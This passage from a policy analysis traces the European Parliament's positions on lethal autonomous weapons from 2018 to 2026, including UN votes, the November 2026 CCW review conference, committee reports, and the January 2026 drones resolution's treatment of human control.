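Austria is the member state whose position is closest to the Parliament's. It proposed treaty negotiations with Brazil and Chile in August 2018, a few weeks before the resolution, so the Parliament cannot have prompted the proposal. In 2022, six other member states (Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden) and Norway suggested outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other autonomous weapons. This ban would be narrower than the one MEPs wanted, since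 a commander can be responsible for a weapon without controlling its choice of target.

EU members have split publicly in UN General Assembly votes. In December 2024 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained on a resolution about autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). All five are on NATO's eastern flank, and fear of Russia probably made them wary of limits on new weapons.

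A year later, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Poland was the only EU member to abstain. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Russia, the United States and Israel among the opponents, but no EU member. Austria had tabled the text, and its EU co-sponsors were Belgium, Ireland and Malta. On the same day, France was the only EU country to vote against a separate resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI.

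The text had become easier to accept by the time the four eastern members stopped abstaining, so their shift does not show that they had adopted the Parliament's view. The 2024 resolution had set up consultations outside the CCW, which 96 states attended in May 2025. Resolution 80/57 provides for no more consultations and asks CCW parties to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It does not call for a ban. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), published after the committee vote in November, Stop Killer Robots called the text modest and expressed disappointment that it did not launch negotiations.

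### The review conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew during 2026. A group of government experts under a Dutch chair had been working since 2024 on a "rolling text", a draft list of what an agreement might contain. By September, 76 states had accepted it as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128. In October a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian.

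But the CCW works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Before the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia had stalled two related meetings by demanding limits on when observers could speak. Its target was the EU, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. Russia also wanted a guarantee that observers would lose the floor if any state complained that they were being political. Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, objected that this amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers said.

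Austria, Belgium and Ireland, with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, had proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over the last two days. The protocol became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday, under the text, states would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed, and states had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument.

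The experts have two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft it. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who presided called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed the deal but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

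There is little sign that the Parliament affected any of this. Russia and the United States, the main opponents of a binding mandate, have no reason to heed its resolutions. The Parliament may have had some influence on the EU governments that came to support negotiations by 2026, since campaigners in those countries could cite its votes. But the likelier cause seems to be that those governments had spent years working on the rolling text, which by then gave them something concrete to negotiate.

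Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate one among themselves outside the CCW. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross, whom Løvold cites, has urged Norway and others to prepare such a process on the model of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. This would remove the Russian veto, but it would produce the kind of agreement Mogherini warned about in 2018, one without the main military powers. The model has also lost support inside the EU. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland have left the mine ban treaty since December 2025 because they want the option of using mines against a Russian attack.

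## Autonomous weapons and AI diplomacy in the committees' regular texts

The resolutions of 2014, 2018 and 2021 were one-off texts. AFET and SEDE also routinely draft recommendations and annual reports, and by 2026 most of these no longer mentioned autonomous weapons.

### Recommendations on the UN General Assembly

In July 2018, two months before their main resolution on autonomous weapons, MEPs adopted a recommendation that included a call to ban such weapons. It passed by 390 votes to 103, with 110 abstentions. The call for a ban probably didn't lose it many votes, since the September resolution, which dealt only with autonomous weapons, won far more support.

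The recommendation of 20 May 2026 passed by 369 votes to 160, with 112 abstentions, and does not mention autonomous weapons. In its paragraph on disarmament, the European Parliament blames a new arms race largely on the nuclear build-up in Russia, China and North Korea. It asks all nuclear-armed states to stop expanding their arsenals and calls for stronger instruments against chemical and biological weapons. The larger vote against the text is not evidence of members' views on autonomous weapons, because the text also covers Gaza, Iran, migration and reform of the Security Council.

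The same 2026 recommendation does not repeat the Parliament's demand for limits on the weapons, but it does call for new international legal instruments that define when states may act in self-defence against armed groups and other non-state actors. In 2014 the Parliament had left self-defence out of its rules on drone strikes.

The recommendation refers to autonomous weapons only indirectly. It reaffirms support for the Pact for the Future, a 2024 UN declaration in which governments promised to press ahead with talks on these weapons. MEPs endorsed the pact for its general aims of peace, development and UN reform, and did not single out that promise.

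AFET's 2026 text covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but not autonomous weapons. A sentence on them would have fitted in the same paragraph and been timely, as the CCW review conference was six months away. AFET might have left the subject to SEDE, which took over arms control at the end of 2024, but that would not explain why it still covered the other weapons.

### The annual reports of January 2026

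The Parliament adopted its annual reports on the CFSP and the CSDP on 21 January 2026. AFET's CFSP report contains nothing on autonomous weapons or on human control over the use of force. It mentions AI in a list of the kinds of diplomacy the EU practises and in a proposal for joint innovation hubs with India.

In the report, the European Parliament insists that the High Representative should reply in writing to each of its requests. The report makes no request about autonomous weapons, so MEPs gave up a simple way of finding out what she was doing about them.

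SEDE's report, the European Parliament's *Implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2026), covers weapons in more detail but does not discuss limits on their autonomy either. MEPs regret the weakening of arms control and want the EU to play a much stronger role in it, especially on weapons of mass destruction. They also want better rules for the military use of space and for anti-satellite weapons. The report lists AI among the capabilities Europe needs to develop, along with missiles, ammunition and drones. MEPs urge European armed forces and arms companies to learn from Ukraine's experience, "especially as regards unmanned and autonomous systems".

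Two passages could still help those who want restrictions. In the first, MEPs want the EDF's planned successor, the European Competitiveness Fund, to keep "all the criteria and modalities" of the existing defence programmes, in particular the EDF's criteria. Read literally, this means keeping the EDF's exclusion of certain autonomous weapons. The passage is about defence budgets and does not name the exclusion, so its drafters may have been thinking of other conditions, such as which companies are eligible. But a negotiator who wanted to keep the exclusion could cite the passage.

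The second passage concerns voting in the Council, where SEDE's report calls for majority decisions on foreign and defence policy, except on mandates for military operations. Under that rule, a single government could no longer block a common EU position on autonomous weapons. AFET's report proposes majority voting only for decisions without military or defence implications, which might well exclude a position on a weapons treaty. SEDE's proposal would probably require a change to the EU treaty, so it would not resolve the deadlock quickly.

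### The drones resolution

A day later, on 22 January, MEPs adopted SEDE's *Drones and new systems of warfare* (European Parliament, 2026). Its rapporteur was Reinis Pozņaks, a Latvian member of the conservative ECR group. Parliament's official summary records 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions, but omits the paragraphs on AI and human control.

Paragraph 177 encourages the EDF to support AI for the "autonomous operation and navigation of drones". Paragraph 179 warns that fully autonomous drones will make the work of military and civil emergency planners much harder, and mentions swarms, strikes deep behind the front and targeted assassinations. Paragraph 180 asks member states to keep new weapons within international law and to follow a "human-in-the-loop principle", so that people retain meaningful control over the use of lethal force.

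If "in the loop" has its usual meaning, that a person approves each attack, paragraph 180 is stricter than the Lebreton resolution of 2021. Several other paragraphs call for more autonomy, and not all of them are easy to reconcile with it:

| Paragraph | What MEPs want | Can a person still approve each lethal attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | AI-guided interception, to make it cheaper to shoot down drones | The rule does not apply if nobody is on board the target |
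| 57 | Drone strike teams with "autonomous decision cycles" in army brigades | Probably, since the previous paragraph praises control at platoon level and the autonomy seems to belong to the team |
| 81 and 120 | Investment in swarm autonomy and AI autonomy | Yes, if the drones fly and search by themselves but do not attack |
| 177 | EDF support for autonomous operation and navigation | Yes for navigation, but "operation" could include the attack |
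| 248 | Places where operators can train in "autonomous targeting" | Only if the operator confirms the target |

Most of this is consistent if autonomy means flying, navigating and searching, while a person decides whether to kill. The EDF's exclusion also limits how broadly anyone can interpret paragraph 177.

The example in paragraph 177 is harder to reconcile with paragraph 180. MEPs recall Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on air bases deep inside Russia in June 2025, and the technology that enabled its drones to "autonomously identify and engage military targets". Those are the critical functions. If the drones performed both without an operator's approval, MEPs were presenting as a model something that paragraph 180 would forbid whenever people were likely to die.

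The conflict arises when the enemy jams a drone's radio link. Suppose a drone finds a rocket launcher with three soldiers in the cab and then loses its link. Under paragraph 180 it may not fire, because nobody can approve the attack. To hit the launcher anyway, an army has to let the drone decide or find a link that the enemy cannot jam. The resolution recommends AI autonomy, but also jam-resistant data links and drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable limits where a drone can fly but lets the operator control it without radio.

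Paragraph 134 states that funding for drones should be "based exclusively on criteria of efficiency, security, resilience and operational performance". Read literally, this leaves no room for an ethical test or for the EDF's exclusion, even though MEPs had voted the day before to keep the EDF's criteria. The heading above the paragraph refers to environmental, social and governance conditions, so the wording was probably directed at those. A non-binding resolution cannot override the EDF regulation, but opponents of the exclusion could quote the paragraph in talks on the next fund.

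None of the resolution's 327 paragraphs calls for a treaty, a ban or a common EU position on autonomous weapons. The last third covers training, cooperation with NATO and Ukraine, supply chains and counter-terrorism. It comes closest to international rules when it suggests that the EU work with other major drone-producing states to bring their regulations closer together. It also proposes a framework for the responsible use of defence technology in EU missions, with advice from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights on reducing civilian harm and holding people to account.

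Earlier in the text, MEPs ask the Commission for binding EU rules on military drone operations, covering rules of engagement and ethical safeguards. The stated purpose is to help European forces operate together and act faster. The paragraph does not specify the ethical safeguards. The request is ambitious because the EU treaty rules out legislation in foreign and defence policy.

The preamble refers to UN recommendations on LAWS and to six earlier resolutions of the Parliament, but not to those of 2014, 2018 or 2021. Paragraph 180 therefore keeps the principle of human control but drops the demand for an international ban that used to accompany it. It also leaves each government to apply the principle for itself.

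### Defence first or a ban first

Members who put defence against Russia first can draw on most of the resolution. According to the resolution, drones have caused more casualties in Ukraine than any other weapon, and Russia produces several million a year, more than the United States and Europe combined. Russia and China bring out new designs every three to six months, while the CCW's experts have two years just to draft an instrument that may not be binding. The European Parliament's *Parliament condemns Russia’s drone incursions in the EU* (2026) reports that MEPs adopted a resolution in June 2026 condemning Russian drone flights into member states.

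On this view, a ban would most harm the states that obeyed it. If Russia jammed European drones while its own could attack without a link to an operator, European soldiers would die because their drones could not receive approval to attack. Compliance would also be very hard to check. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that needs an operator's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can turn the first into the second.

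Supporters of a ban can start from the same facts. Cheap drones and rapid copying mean that software for finding and killing people would soon spread beyond responsible armies. According to the resolution, terrorist groups already use drones to attack politicians. Once the software is widespread, a treaty would require armies to give up something they rely on, which is harder than stopping them from adopting it. Europe also has a selfish reason for caution. If Russia attacked a member state, much of the fighting would take place among European civilians, who would suffer from a European drone's mistakes.

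The two camps disagree mainly about whether drones should attack crewed targets after losing their link to an operator. A ban on machines that choose and attack people would still allow drones to navigate without satellites, search for vehicles or ram other drones. The defence-first camp has a serious point, because giving up attacks on crewed targets could lead to deaths and lost battles. But this argument supports allowing a narrow class of weapons against military vehicles, and gives little support to machines that hunt individual people. The resolution does not draw this distinction. It calls for anti-tank and anti-personnel drone units down to company level, and applies the same sentence about human control to all of them.

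SEDE and AFET's human rights subcommittee discussed the subject again at a workshop in July 2026, and a study for the Parliament on AI in military systems followed in September. Like Melzer's 2013 study, such work can inform members but does not commit the Parliament to a position.

### AFET's wider AI diplomacy

AFET has been more active on the politics of civilian technology. In the January CFSP report, it wanted the EU to treat digital diplomacy as a strategic interest. It also condemned sanctions against a former commissioner and others responsible for the Digital Services Act, the EU law that regulates online platforms. It added that EU legislation is not up for negotiation with other countries.

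That limits cooperation with the United States, which had imposed those sanctions. AFET still wanted to work with American federal and state officials on security and technology. But it regretted the US withdrawal from many international organisations, including UN bodies, and concluded that Europe should depend less on the United States.

The committee has looked for other partners, mainly among democracies. The proposed hubs with India would bring together companies and researchers working on AI, semiconductors and green hydrogen. According to the European Parliament's *East Asia* (2026), AFET also called in June 2026 for closer diplomatic, security and economic ties with like-minded partners in East Asia.

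AFET approaches China more warily. Its January report describes China as a partner, a competitor and a rival, and suggests cooperation on climate change, global health and development, but not on AI. A delegation went to Beijing and Shanghai in July to discuss the geopolitical side of the relationship. The European Parliament's *Foreign Affairs Committee MEPs conclude mission to China* (2026) stresses the EU's commitment to dialogue.

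AFET's May recommendation backs the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology. As a result of the compact, the UN set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, both of which deal only with non-military uses. The recommendation's other concern about AI is disinformation, including the use of large language models by hostile foreign actors. On the same day, MEPs adopted a resolution on AI and trade by a much larger majority, 527 votes to 62, with 59 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*, they expect AI to reduce costs for small exporters and help customs officers with inspections.

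The Parliament has had a formal say over one AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It consented to the convention in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The convention is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it excludes matters of national defence. Like the EU's AI Act, it therefore leaves autonomous weapons to other negotiations.

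### The debate and resolution of autumn 2026

By the autumn MEPs were discussing AI as a danger to international security in its own right. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes a debate in Strasbourg on 22 October in which several members compared its risks to those of nuclear weapons. Members broadly supported talks with the United States and China. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who was rapporteur for a recent package of changes to EU AI rules, said that "we have to start talking to people that we don't agree with".

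Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, listed forums where such talks could take place, including the G7, the G20, the UN's AI summits and the international network of AI safety institutes. He wanted joint work on verification and on evaluating AI models. Members agreed less about the EU's own rules. Some wanted to revive a proposal on liability for harm caused by AI, but the Commission defended its decision to withdraw it.

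Three weeks later, on 12 November, the Parliament passed a resolution on the institutional aspects of AI in European integration by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. Its subject suggests that it came from the Committee on Constitutional Affairs, which handles institutional questions of integration, rather than from AFET or SEDE. Most of the demands summarised in The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) concern elections, fundamental rights and the EU's own use of AI. MEPs insisted, for example, that AI must not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions, which resembles their earlier demands on weapons.

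They also want the EU to take a leading role in reaching an international agreement, along the lines of nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies that affect global security and society. That description is broad enough to include autonomous weapons, and the vote came four days before the CCW review conference opened in Geneva. But the model differs from the ban that MEPs sought in 2018. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, bars the other members from having them, and relies on inspectors to track nuclear material.

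The same bargain for autonomous weapons would let the leading military powers keep what they already had, whereas the 2018 resolution called for a ban that applied to everyone. Inspection would also be harder, because software can be copied without leaving anything to count. The bargain is better suited to the most advanced general-purpose AI, because training it takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could at least try to trace.
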